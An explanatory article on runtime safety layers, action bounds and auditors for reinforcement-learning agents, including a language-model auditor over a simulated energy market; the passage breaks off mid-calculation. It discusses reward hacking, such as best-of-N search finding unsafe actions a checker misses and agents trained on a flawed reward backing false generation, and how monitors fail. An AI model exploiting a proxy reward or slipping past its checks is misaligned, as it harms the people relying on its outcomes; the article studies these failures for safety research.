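# Runtime safety layers for reinforcement-learning agents: action bounds and auditing

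## How a runtime safety layer works

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software tries an action, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. A runtime safety layer is software, or a person, that can change the trained program's actions before they take effect. Engineers have added such layers to programs that trade in an energy-market benchmark, cool commercial buildings, fly a test fighter aircraft and use software tools on a person's behalf. A layer can be as simple as a rule that no heater may run above 3 kilowatts, or it can include a record of every change and a reviewer who examines doubtful actions.

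### The vocabulary, with a heater

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70 °F. The *state* is the current situation, which here is the room temperature, such as 65 °F. The *action* is what the controller does next, which is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is the number the controller then receives, +1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the controller switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds of trial and error, it learns to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm. This learned rule, which gives an action (or a probability for each possible action) in every state, is the *policy*, and the *agent* is whatever follows it.

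Training aims past the next reward at the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and a cold room needs one step of heating before it comes into range, heating gives rewards of 0, 1 and 1 over three steps, for a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Leaving the heater off gives a return of 0, so the agent learns to heat even though the first step gives no reward.

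Controllers for whole buildings have the same parts, but more of them. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight zones of a residential testbed in Morocco. The state has 84 entries (temperatures, weather, occupants, power use), and the agent's action, taken every ten minutes, is a set of 16 temperature setpoints. The reward penalizes energy use and each degree by which any zone falls outside a comfort band of 20–26 °C.

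### Four ways to change an action

Call the state $s$, the *proposed action* $a$ (what the policy asked for) and the *executed action* $\tilde a$ (what the heater carries out). The layer is then a function:

$$\tilde a = L(s, a)$$

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a function of this kind and sets two requirements for a perfect one. Its output must always lie in $A_{\text{ok}}(s)$, the set of actions allowed in state $s$, whatever the policy proposed, and it must leave an already allowed action unchanged. Whenever $\tilde a$ differs from $a$, the layer has intervened, and an *intervention log* records both values, the condition that triggered the intervention, and the reason for the change.

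An engineer can write down the allowed set as an *action bound*, a hard limit that applies whatever the policy proposes. A *planner*, which may be a person or a program, can set new bounds and review rules for each period of operation. A program can also compute the set from a model of the environment, in which case the layer is called a *shield*.

The simplest operation is clipping to an interval from $l$ to $u$:

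$$L(s,a) = \min(\max(a, l),\, u)$$

If a heater may run between 0 and 3 kW, the safety layer reduces a proposed 4.2 kW to 3 kW and leaves a proposed 2.5 kW unchanged. Such bounds are common in building control. Ziadi and colleagues restrict heating setpoints to 15–23 °C and cooling setpoints to 23–30 °C, so that the two ranges meet at 23 °C and the system never heats and cools a zone at once.

An interval is no help when a limit ties several quantities together. Suppose two heaters share a circuit that carries at most 5 kW. The layer can then use projection, which picks the allowed action nearest to the proposed one:

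$$L(s,a) = \arg\min_{b \,\in\, A_{\text{ok}}(s)} \lVert b - a \rVert^2$$

Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest allowed one. Clipping is the simple case, where the allowed actions form a single interval. Here, a proposal of (4, 3) kW exceeds the limit by 2 kW, and the nearest allowed pair is (3, 2). A proposal of (5, 4) kW is also replaced with (3, 2). Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing, meaning that many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action. An auditor who sees only executed actions therefore cannot tell a policy that slightly exceeds the limit from one that exceeds it by a lot.

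Projection needs a measure of distance, and Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a list of separate options may not have one. For such lists there is masking, which strikes out forbidden options before the policy picks. The remaining probabilities keep their proportions and scale up until they add to 1 again:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in A_{\text{ok}}(s)} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in A_{\text{ok}}(s), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

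Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose a heater has four settings, off, low, medium and high, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If "high" is forbidden, the layer divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.6, and they become 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. Masking doesn't strictly fit the form $L(s,a)$, because it works on the policy's whole list of probabilities and the agent never proposes a forbidden action. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes layers that act before the agent's choice from layers that act after it. A mask leaves no refused proposals to inspect unless the log also stores the original probabilities.

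Replacement, finally, discards a forbidden proposal altogether and substitutes a fallback $\psi(s)$:

$$L(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in A_{\text{ok}}(s) \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the limit is 3 kW and the fallback is an ordinary thermostat whose current output is 1 kW, the layer replaces a proposal of 4.2 kW with 1 kW. It does the same to a proposal of 3.1 kW, which clipping would have reduced only to 3 kW. The fallback can be a trusted controller, as in the aircraft, or an allowed action picked at random; Krasowski and colleagues found both in the literature. Designers also combine the operations. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a car controller that masks dangerous lane changes and switches to adaptive cruise control if no safe action remains.

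All four operations limit actions, but that alone doesn't keep the outcome within limits. A room at 25.9 °C with a radiator full of hot water will pass 26 °C even if the heater goes to zero immediately, so the layer has to step in earlier to keep the temperature in bounds. Krasowski and colleagues count an action as safe only if every state it may lead to is safe and also offers at least one safe action. Checking this requires a model of how the room responds, and the model has to cover everything the real room might do.

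### What an auditor adds

A fixed limit of 3 kW allows heating at 2.5 kW at five on a Sunday morning. Whether that makes sense depends on facts the limit doesn't take into account, such as a wedding in the hall at nine or a window that has jammed open. A *trigger*, which is a measured condition such as "more than 2 kW in a room with nobody in it", selects actions for review. An *auditor* then approves or revises them, and it can use the booking calendar and maintenance notes to decide. It leaves the 2.5 kW unchanged if there is a wedding and cuts it to, say, 0.5 kW if the window is open.

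Checking an action takes time. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) note in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* that indoor temperature and carbon dioxide change slowly enough to leave several minutes between control actions. They also describe buildings where the owners carry out a program's recommendations by hand. Many other systems do not allow such delays. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a layer usually cannot halt the environment while it checks an action, and must decide immediately whether to execute or replace it.

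Reviews also cost money, whether the auditor is an employee or a large language model. An agent that acts every ten minutes makes 52,560 decisions a year. A trigger that selects 2 per cent of them produces about 1,050 reviews, which one person can handle. Reviewing every decision would be a full-time job for several people. The choice of trigger therefore matters a great deal, because nobody reviews the decisions it doesn't select.

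A safety layer can also misjudge an action. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports how often this happened with an automatic checker of robot movements in simulation. A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements proposes N candidates, the checker predicts the outcome of each, and the robot carries out the one with the best score. In some cases the robot carried out a movement despite a predicted violation, because the movement's task score outweighed the penalty. Rejecting every candidate predicted to be unsafe prevents this, but it doesn't help when the checker fails to predict a violation. Under that stricter rule, the number of decisions with a missed violation rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. With more candidates, the search more often finds an unsafe movement that scores well and that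 the checker predicts to be safe.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes the same mechanism in hard filters generally. A few unsafe options pass the filter, and picking the highest-reward option from those that passed can make the unsafe ones increasingly likely to be selected. An auditor's error rate on ordinary actions therefore probably understates its error rate on actions that an optimiser has selected.

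### Reward, training constraint or runtime layer

Someone who wants the room never to exceed 26 °C can put that limit in a runtime safety layer, in the reward, or in the training procedure as a constraint. These three approaches differ greatly in what they guarantee.

When a limit is written into the reward as a penalty, the agent can still break it if it gains more elsewhere. If it loses 5 points for an hour above 26 °C but gains 6 points somewhere else by overheating, it will overheat. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a collision penalised by 100 points. The agent may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more that way, or if training has left it with a poor estimate of the penalty. For the simulated zones in Morocco, Ziadi and colleagues trained two agents with different standard algorithms under the same comfort penalty. The first had at least one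 zone outside the comfort band in 15.4 per cent of time steps. The second saved far more energy (27.6 per cent against 2.4) but had a zone outside the band in 37.8 per cent of steps. Both did better than a simple rule-based controller, at 46.6 per cent, but the penalty did not reliably keep either agent within the band. Ziadi and colleagues also offer a mathematical certificate that the first policy keeps the zones inside the band once they are there, which is hard to reconcile with the 15.4 per cent.

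A constraint during training separates what the designer wants from what must stay scarce. Each step now yields a reward and a cost, for instance 1 for every hour above 26 °C, and the agent has to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return $J(\pi)$ whose expected total cost $J_c(\pi)$ stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

This is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) takes as the standard framework of the field. A common way to solve it is to train on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and to raise $\lambda$ for as long as the cost is over budget, so nobody has to guess the right $\lambda$ in advance. But the constraint applies only to the average cost. With a budget of two overheated hours a month, a policy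 that overheats the room for twelve hours in January and not at all in the next five months still meets the budget. Oh and colleagues object to the framework for this reason, since it tolerates rare disasters on single runs. Bista adds that the agent can break the constraint during training, before $\lambda$ has settled.

A runtime layer is meant to keep the executed action within the allowed set at every step. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a simulated air-handling unit whose reward measures only how far the room is from 22 °C, not air quality. A fixed rule overrides any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million, however well or badly the agent has learned, so the designer doesn't have to weigh stale air against warmth. *FAITH* (2026) divides the work in the same way for systems with many components. The policy trains on the task reward with no safety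 term, and a separate filter turns each proposed action into an executed one. That filter is itself trained, so it provides a weaker guarantee than a fixed rule.

Even with the fixed rule, safety holds only while the layer is in use, as Könighofer and colleagues note. It also holds only to the extent that the allowed set is correct. If the model used to define that set underestimates how fast the room warms up, the layer will execute an action that overheats the room.

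### When the reward itself is wrong

So far the reward has been a fair statement of what people want. A *misspecified objective* is a reward that an agent can raise by behaviour its designers did not want. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, writes $\hat R$ for the *proxy reward*, the signal on which the agent trains, and $R^*$ for the *true objective*, the outcome that the signal was supposed to stand for. The gap between them is

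$$\Delta(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) - R^*(s,a)$$

and the danger lies in actions for which this gap is large and positive, because they look much better to the training process than they are.

Heating control gives an agent many ways to exploit a poorly specified reward. If the reward covers only comfort and electricity, the agent can switch a heat pump on and off all day without being penalized for the wear. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) adds a penalty of €0.0133 for each compressor start, which is the price of a new compressor (about €2,000) spread over some 150,000 starts. In *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026), the reward's comfort term is zero whenever the building is unoccupied, regardless of the temperature. This is reasonable if cold can't damage anything in the empty building, but it is a misspecification if water pipes in the outer wall could freeze.

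Suppose there are, and the night is frosty. Electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the building is empty, and the proxy reward consists of the electricity bill alone. The owner would also like the pipes not to burst. With invented figures for the expected damage, one hour looks like this, in cents:

| Heater power | Proxy reward | Expected pipe damage | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kW | 0 | 500 | −500 |
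| 1 kW | −30 | 200 | −230 |
| 2 kW | −60 | 0 | −60 |
| 3 kW | −90 | 0 | −90 |

Without limits, the agent turns the heater off. An upper limit of 2 kW may be a good idea for fire safety, but it only removes the last row, so the agent still turns the heater off. A lower limit of 1 kW removes the first row, and the agent moves to 1 kW, the cheapest setting left. This is an improvement, since the expected loss falls from 500 to 230 cents, but the pipes still freeze. Only a lower limit of 2 kW gives the owner what he wants, and whoever sets it must already know about the pipes and could have put that knowledge into the reward.

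The central difficulty with using a layer against a bad objective is that a limit removes actions but leaves the agent's ranking of the remaining ones unchanged. In the masking formula, "medium" is one and a half times as likely as "low" both before and after the mask. If the agent goes on training behind the layer, the order may shift, because a limit on tomorrow's actions can change the long-run value of today's, but the reward that determines the order stays the same. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent trained to the optimum behind a perfect layer earns as high a return as the best policy that never leaves the safe states. That return is measured under the given reward, so if the reward ignores the pipes, the agent is optimal only by a measure that ignores them. Singha concludes more generally that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward.

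An auditor is more likely than a fixed limit to catch this problem, because the building's files may well contain a note about the pipes. But the auditor reviews only what the trigger selects, and hardly anyone would think to flag turning off the heating in an empty building at night.

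## A language-model planner and auditor over an energy-market agent

*SolarChain-Eval* (Ou, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses a language model as both planner and auditor for a reinforcement-learning agent that runs a simulated solar power market hour by hour. The language model sets the agent's action bounds each day and reviews the hours in which something looks wrong.

### The market and its reward

The market covers 50 solar installations in five Chinese cities during April 2026. The weather data are real, but the installations, the factories that buy the power and the trades are simulated. Every hour, each installation reports how much electricity it has generated. Of the 36,000 reports, 1,800 are fakes that Ou and colleagues planted as attacks.

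False reports can lead the market to sell electricity that doesn't exist. One way to catch them is to check them against a physical limit: a solar panel can't produce more than its area times its efficiency times the sunlight per square metre, apart from a correction for temperature. A 40-square-metre panel with an efficiency of 20 per cent, in sunlight of 500 watts per square metre, generates at most about 4 kW, so a report of 9 kW must be false. But a report of 3.9 kW from a dusty panel that really produced 2 kW passes the test. *SolarChain* (Ou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier prototype of the market, whose checks failed on exaggerations just below the physical limit. The benchmark labels every planted report as false, so it tests what an agent does about false reports, not whether anyone could find them.

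Once an hour, the agent chooses three numbers:

- The *reward ratio* $\alpha$ is the share of the energy's value that goes to the producers.
- The *liquidity ratio* $\ell$ is the share that goes into a common pool, from which factories can buy immediately.
- The *burn rate* $b$ sets how many of the market's payment tokens the system destroys. In the simulation, a higher burn rate lowers demand, by a quarter at most.

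The two shares may add up to no more than 0.98. None of the three numbers lets the agent reject a particular report. If it wants to support less false generation, it has to support less of everything. With $G$ for the verified generation in an hour and $X$ for the false generation, the benchmark computes

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha + \ell}{0.98}, \qquad V = \frac{\beta X}{G + \beta X}, \qquad \text{artificial liquidity} = \ell \beta X$$

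$\beta$ measures how strongly the agent backs the reported energy. The *violation rate* $V$ is the false part of the supply that counts in the market, and *artificial liquidity* is the false supply that reaches the pool.

Suppose the verified generation is 0.20 MWh, the false generation is 0.02 MWh, and the agent chooses $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\ell = 0.93$. Then $\beta$ is 1, the violation rate is 9 per cent, and the pool gains 0.205 MWh that hour, of which 0.019 MWh is artificial liquidity, or energy that doesn't exist. If the agent lowers $\ell$ to 0.40, the artificial liquidity falls by 80 per cent, to 0.004 MWh. But the pool then gains only 0.084 MWh, so factories may go without power that was available.

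The reward for each hour weighs these effects against each other:

$$R = M - (w_1 D + w_2 J + w_3 U + w_4 F + w_5 \Phi)$$

$M$ is the energy sold. The agent loses points when the pool shrinks ($D$), when its settings jump from one hour to the next ($J$), when demand goes unmet ($U$) and when it treats the cities unequally ($F$). The physics penalty, $\Phi = V + \beta X$, is the violation rate $V$ plus the amount of false energy the agent backs, $X$, weighted by $\beta$. Each $w$ is a fixed weight. Ou and colleagues also trained agents without the physics penalty, which the next section covers.

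Over a day, the trained agents sell about 0.5 MWh and score between −22 and −23.5, so penalties make up nearly all of the score. An agent improves its score mainly by avoiding them.

Some of the physics penalty is probably unavoidable. At night $G$ is zero, so a single false report makes $V$ equal to 1 if the agent backs it at all. Since the agents nearly always put at least a fifth of the energy into the pool, lowering $\ell$ at night barely reduces the violation rate. This would explain why the average rate is so high even though only one report in twenty is false, and why it varies so little between methods, from 0.446 for the best agent to 0.487 for a fixed setting.

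Ou and colleagues trained agents with three standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far the policy can move in one update. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for randomness so that the agent keeps trying alternatives. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the long-run value of each action in a fixed set. Here the set has 125 actions, because each of the three numbers has five possible settings.

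On 90 simulated days per method, SAC scored −22.26 on average and PPO −22.35. A simple rule that reacts only to the current hour scored −23.08, slightly better than DQN at −23.23. SAC and PPO behaved quite differently despite their similar scores. PPO created 0.145 MWh of artificial liquidity a day, more than twice SAC's 0.069 MWh, but SAC had more slippage, meaning its trades moved the price more.

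PPO also learned to keep the producers' share at about 0.05, the lowest value in use. A low share makes sense in this simulation because the generation figures come from a fixed dataset, so paying producers more doesn't increase output. A higher $\alpha$ also increases the backing of false reports. In a real market, the same policy might drive producers away.

### One hour in the layer

Ou and colleagues trained the agents first and inserted the layer between agent and market only for the evaluation. Because the policies stay the same, any change in results must come from the layer. The drawback is that the agents never trained with a layer that alters their actions.

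The planner and the auditor both use the same language model, ChatGPT 5.5 mini, with fixed prompts. At the start of each 24-hour episode, the planner receives a summary of supply and demand, suspicious reports and slippage. It returns lower and upper bounds for $\alpha$, $\ell$ and $b$, which hold for the whole day. It also returns a threshold for each audit trigger, an audit budget, a target audit rate and a cooldown, which is the number of hours that must pass between some audits.

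Suppose the planner allows 0.05–0.50 for $\alpha$, 0.25–0.90 for $\ell$ and 0–0.15 for $b$. At 2 p.m. the agent proposes (0.05, 0.93, 0.20). The layer clips this to (0.05, 0.90, 0.15), the *bounded action* $\bar a_t$. The two shares, $\alpha$ and $\ell$, sum to 0.95, which is within the limit of 0.98.

Next the layer checks four measured signals. Three of them are *hard triggers*, which stand for immediate dangers, and any one of them is enough:

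$$H_t = \left[\, v_t > \tau_v \;\text{ or }\; \frac{G_t - Q_t}{Q_t} < \tau_\Delta \;\text{ or }\; \sigma_t > \tau_\sigma \right]$$

Here $v_t$ is a raw measure of physical violations in the incoming reports, $Q_t$ is demand, $\sigma_t$ is slippage, and each $\tau$ is a threshold set by the planner. The middle condition describes a shortage. With the planner's average threshold of about −0.11, it holds when verified supply is more than 11 per cent below demand.

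The fourth signal is a *soft trigger*, which reacts to sudden changes in the agent's settings:

$$S_t = \left[\, \lVert \bar a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert_1 > \tau_\kappa \right]$$

The double bars with the 1 mean that the layer adds up the absolute changes in the three numbers since the previous hour. If the market executed (0.05, 0.60, 0.10) at one o'clock, the changes are 0, 0.30 and 0.05, for a total of 0.35. This exceeds the planner's average threshold of about 0.17, so the soft trigger fires.

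Whether an audit follows depends on the kind of trigger:

$$\text{audit}_t = H_t \;\text{ or }\; \left( S_t \text{ and } N < B \text{ and } t - t_{\text{last}} > c \right)$$

$N$ is the number of audits so far that day, $B$ is the budget, $t_{\text{last}}$ is the hour of the last audit and $c$ is the cooldown. A hard trigger always leads to an audit, even if the budget is used up. In one example, it is two o'clock, no hard trigger fires, the layer has used two of its six audits and the cooldown is two hours. The auditor reviews the action if the last audit was at ten. If the last audit was at one, the cooldown has not passed, so the market executes (0.05, 0.90, 0.15) without a review.

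The auditor receives the market state, the bounded action, the previous action, the planner's rules and recent market data. It can approve the action or revise it by returning three new numbers, for instance (0.05, 0.70, 0.10). It must also give a risk assessment and a reason, which are logged but do not affect the market. Ordinary code then checks that the reply has exactly the required fields, forces the numbers into the permitted ranges, and passes them to the market.

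These checks guarantee that every executed action is a valid setting, but if the auditor misjudges an hour and returns a harmful setting within the permitted ranges, the market still executes it. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey language models in control systems and conclude that guarantees weaken as the model moves closer to individual actions. They recommend that the model adjust goals and limits from time to time while a controller with proven stability chooses the actions. The planner roughly fits this description, but the auditor doesn't, because its revisions go straight to the market and the trained agent beneath it has no proof of stability.

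*LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (Wadayama, 2026) keeps the language model further from the actions. The system divides transmission power among eight radio channels. Every few seconds, the language model sets each channel's priority and a cap on total power. A conventional optimiser then chooses the power levels, scaling them all down to fit if their sum exceeds the cap. When told to save power while keeping the data rate above a minimum, the model lowered the cap from 40 to about 18 units. The model can choose a bad cap, but only within a fixed range, and none of its replies can make the optimiser exceed the current cap.

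The two systems also respond differently when the language model sends nothing usable. Wadayama's optimiser continues with the last valid settings, whereas in the energy market a missing or malformed reply ends the evaluation run. Ending the run is reasonable in a benchmark, where an unreported substitute would distort the results, but a real market can't stop because of a faulty reply. No such failure occurred in the 12,960 hours that Ou and colleagues logged.

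### Results under the correct reward

Ou and colleagues compared each agent with and without the layer on 90 matched days, 30 for each of three random seeds. Each table cell gives the average without the layer, then with it. Jitter is the sum of the average hourly changes in the three settings.

| Agent | Daily reward | Jitter | Artificial liquidity (MWh) | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −22.35 → −22.44 | 0.061 → 0.083 | 0.145 → 0.138 | 0.452 → 0.457 |
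| SAC | −22.26 → −22.32 | 0.144 → 0.115 | 0.069 → 0.076 | 0.446 → 0.453 |
| DQN | −23.23 → −23.51 | 0.112 → 0.094 | 0.130 → 0.141 | 0.469 → 0.478 |
| Mean | −22.61 → −22.76 | 0.105 → 0.097 | 0.1146 → 0.1181 | 0.4557 → 0.4626 |

The layer reduced every agent's reward, though never by much more than 1 per cent, and made SAC and DQN steadier. It was meant to reduce the risk from false reports, but the results on that were slightly worse with the layer than without it. The violation rate rose for all three agents. The mean increase was 0.007, about a sixth of the 0.041 range across all the methods in the benchmark, including random choice. Mean artificial liquidity rose by 3 per cent, with a fall for PPO and increases for SAC and DQN.

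The logged actions suggest a reason. With the layer, the average liquidity ratio rose for every agent, for example from 0.40 to 0.48 for PPO. The agents often went down to about 0.20 without the layer but rarely below 0.25 with it, probably because the planner had set 0.25 as a lower bound on many days. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, raising $\ell$ from 0.20 to 0.25 increases artificial liquidity by half, because $\ell$ enters the formula twice, once directly and once through $\beta$. A bound that looks like a modest precaution against an empty pool thus forces the agent to support more false generation in the hours when its own policy would put little into the pool. Lower bounds can't explain the whole increase for PPO, however, so some of the auditor's revisions must have raised the ratio too.

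PPO's higher jitter also has a plausible explanation. PPO was already the steadiest of the three agents, and Ou and colleagues attribute the increase to frequent clipping and revisions. Suppose the agent would have kept $\ell$ at 0.40 for three hours, but the auditor cuts it to 0.25 in the second. If the agent proposes 0.40 again in the third hour and nobody reviews it, $\ell$ jumps twice instead of staying constant. For an agent whose actions already jump often, the same revision may remove as many jumps as it adds.

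The auditor reviewed between 34 and 37 per cent of hours and revised more than 95 per cent of the actions it saw. A good auditor would revise that many if the triggers selected only dangerous actions, but an auditor that revised everything it received would have nearly the same rate. Telling the two apart requires giving the auditor actions known to be safe and counting how many it revises, and also counting the dangerous actions it approves or never sees. Ou and colleagues have measured neither, and list both as future work.

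The triggers may not identify the hours when intervention would help. The shortage trigger held in 44 per cent of hours, whichever agent was running the market. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and an April night lasts about 44 per cent of the day, so this trigger was probably detecting darkness. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, point out that two situations with the same risk of failure can differ in whether an intervention helps, and that estimating the risk more accurately doesn't remove the problem. For example, a shortage at midnight is real, but revising $\alpha$, $\ell$ or $b$ cannot increase solar output.

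The figures don't quite match the printed rule either. If every hard trigger led to an audit, the auditor would have reviewed at least 44 per cent of hours, but at least 7 per cent of hours met a hard condition and weren't reviewed. The planner's target audit rate, which doesn't appear in the formula, may have reduced the number of audits.

The paper also gives no results for the rule-based planner and auditor in its released code, which use the same triggers and checks as the language-model versions. It is therefore unclear whether the language model did better than a few fixed rules or revisions at random hours would have.

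*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) includes such a comparison. A small language model answers questions in several steps, and a second model, the critic, interrupts it when an answer seems to be going wrong. The success rate was 57 per cent without interruptions, 51 per cent with the critic, and 49 per cent with equally frequent interruptions that ignored the critic's judgement. Interruptions that ignored the critic therefore lowered the success rate by about eight points, and the critic's timing recovered about two of them. A stricter critic, which interrupted only when the predicted risk was higher, reached 54 per cent, still below the rate with no critic. The energy-market layer might have the same problem, since it also lowered every agent's reward. Without a similar control, nobody can separate the effect of the auditor's judgement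 from the effect of its interference.

### A rule-based auditor for video streaming

An auditor can also be a single inequality, as in *SafeSABR* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which handles video streaming over Starlink. The speed of this satellite internet service can collapse within seconds when a connection passes from one satellite to the next. The player downloads the video in four-second chunks and picks one of six bitrates for each, from 3 to 120 megabits per second. Higher bitrates look better but take longer to download. If the player's buffer of stored video runs out before the next chunk arrives, playback stalls.

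The agent that picks the bitrates earns the following reward for each chunk, with $r_t$ for the bitrate in megabits per second and $\rho_t$ for the seconds of stalling:

$$q_t = r_t - 40\,\rho_t - \lvert r_t - r_{t-1} \rvert$$

Under this reward, the agent can score higher by allowing a short stall. If a viewer is already watching at 120 megabits, the agent gets 80 points for another chunk at 120 with a one-second stall, and zero for switching to 60 without a stall, because the penalty for changing bitrate cancels the points for the new chunk. An agent that maximises the average reward can therefore accept some stalls, and a few sessions then go badly wrong.

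Xie and colleagues reduce this risk in two places. They first train the policy to imitate an expert program that knows the future speed of the connection. They then continue with PPO and add a penalty for the 10 per cent of sessions with the most stalling. After training, an auditor checks every bitrate $a$ before the download starts:

$$\frac{\text{size}(a)}{\hat c} \le b - g$$

The left side is the expected download time, the size of the chunk divided by a cautious forecast $\hat c$ of the connection speed. The right side is the video left in the buffer, $b$ seconds, minus a safety margin $g$. The algorithm has four steps:

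1. Take the bitrate that the policy requests.
2. Forecast the connection speed and find all bitrates that pass the check.
3. Execute the highest of these that is no higher than the request.
4. If there is none, execute the lowest bitrate on the menu.

Suppose the buffer holds 5 seconds, the margin is 1 second, the forecast is 80 megabits per second and the policy selects a bitrate of 120. The chunk would contain 480 megabits and take 6 seconds to download, which is more than the 4 seconds available. At the next lower bitrate, 60, the chunk takes 3 seconds, so the player downloads that version. If the forecast drops to 2 megabits per second, even the lowest bitrate takes 6 seconds. No safe action is left, so the player downloads that version anyway and may stall.

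The forecast is the weak point, because an overestimate lets unsafe bitrates through. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed the forecasting method in *Risk-Aware Safe Throughput Forecasting for Starlink Networks*. They train several forecasters that aim below the most likely speed by different amounts, then measure on separate data how often each one overestimates the speed. From those that overestimate no more often than a chosen limit, say 20 per cent of forecasts, they pick the one with the smallest average error, so that the forecast is no more cautious than the limit requires.

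Xie and colleagues tested the policy with and without each safeguard on 79 recorded connections not used in training. They measured video quality as the total reward for a session of 48 chunks.

| Policy | Video quality | Mean stalling per session | Sessions with over 10 s of stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4,738 | 8.88 s | 28.7% |
| With risk training | 4,684 | 4.74 s | 17.3% |
| With auditor | 4,658 | 3.15 s | 9.7% |
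| With both | 4,631 | 2.50 s | 7.2% |

Each safeguard helps on its own, the auditor more than the risk training. Adding the auditor to the risk-trained policy reduces the share of badly interrupted sessions from 17.3 to 7.2 per cent and lowers video quality by about 1 per cent. The auditor changes only 4.3 per cent of requests, or about two chunks per session. In one difficult session, stalling fell from 31.4 to 2.9 seconds and the quality score nearly doubled, because the penalty for the long stall had been much larger than the gain from the sharper picture.

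Some older methods without a learned policy are safer still. RobustMPC, which plans five chunks ahead using recent speeds, had severe stalling in 3.8 per cent of sessions and a quality score of 4,568. The complete system's quality score is 1.4 per cent higher, but it has roughly twice as many sessions with severe stalling. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much viewers mind stalls.

Xie and colleagues found that the check missed a danger in 20.5 per cent of the decisions they examined, meaning that video at the bitrate it allowed took longer to download than the buffer minus the margin. During the slowest 30 per cent of moments, the forecast was too high 69.3 per cent of the time. The forecaster was the best of the four they compared, but it errs most often when errors are most harmful. The auditor still prevents most of the long stalls, probably because a slightly optimistic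 forecast is enough to rule out a bitrate that is far too high.

The energy market would allow a similar check. The benchmark already computes the false generation $X$, so a rule could lower the liquidity ratio until artificial liquidity falls below a cap. In the earlier example, with 0.02 MWh of false generation and $\alpha$ at 0.05, a cap of 0.005 MWh for the hour requires $\ell$ to be at most 0.47. The rule needs only simple arithmetic, not a language model. However, lowering $\ell$ from 0.93 to 0.47 also cuts the energy that reaches the pool by about half, and nearly all of the energy removed is real generation.

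## The same layer over an agent trained on the wrong reward

Ou and colleagues also trained PPO, SAC and DQN on a reward without the physics penalty:

$$R' = M - (w_1 D + w_2 J + w_3 U + w_4 F)$$

The other terms are unchanged, but $R'$ no longer penalizes the agents for backing false generation. It is therefore a proxy reward with a known fault, and the original reward $R$ represents the true objective. The benchmark still measured violations and artificial liquidity, so the damage stayed visible. Ou and colleagues then ran the agents with and without the same planner and auditor, again on 90 matched days each.

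### What the agents learned

Without the penalty, all three agents put far more energy into the common pool. PPO's average liquidity ratio rose from 0.40 to 0.85, SAC's from 0.43 to 0.76 and DQN's from 0.52 to 0.76. A full pool makes it easier to sell energy and meet demand, and $R'$ does not penalise filling it partly with energy that doesn't exist. Mean artificial liquidity rose 76 per cent, from 0.1146 to 0.2012 MWh a day.

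Under the faulty reward, slippage fell from 0.0153 to 0.0129 and jitter from 0.105 to 0.028, so an operator who watched only prices and the steadiness of the settings would have preferred these agents. The average daily score also rose, from −22.61 to 0.28, but the two scores come from different formulas, and most of the gain is probably due to the missing penalty.

The agents may be filling the pool as far as possible, which supports false and genuine reports alike, rather than exploiting the false reports as Ou and colleagues describe. They might do much the same in a market with no false reports. Training them on data without the 1,800 planted reports would test this. If the liquidity ratio still climbs to about 0.8, the false reports aren't causing this behavior.

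### How much of the harm the layer offset

The table gives average artificial liquidity in MWh per day. The last column is the share of the increase that the layer removed.

| Agent | Correct reward, no layer | Wrong reward, no layer | Wrong reward, with layer | Share of rise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.1453 | 0.2238 | 0.1977 | 33% |
| SAC | 0.0686 | 0.1925 | 0.1908 | 1% |
| DQN | 0.1298 | 0.1874 | 0.1820 | 9% |
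| Mean | 0.1146 | 0.2012 | 0.1901 | 13% |

For the mean, the calculation is

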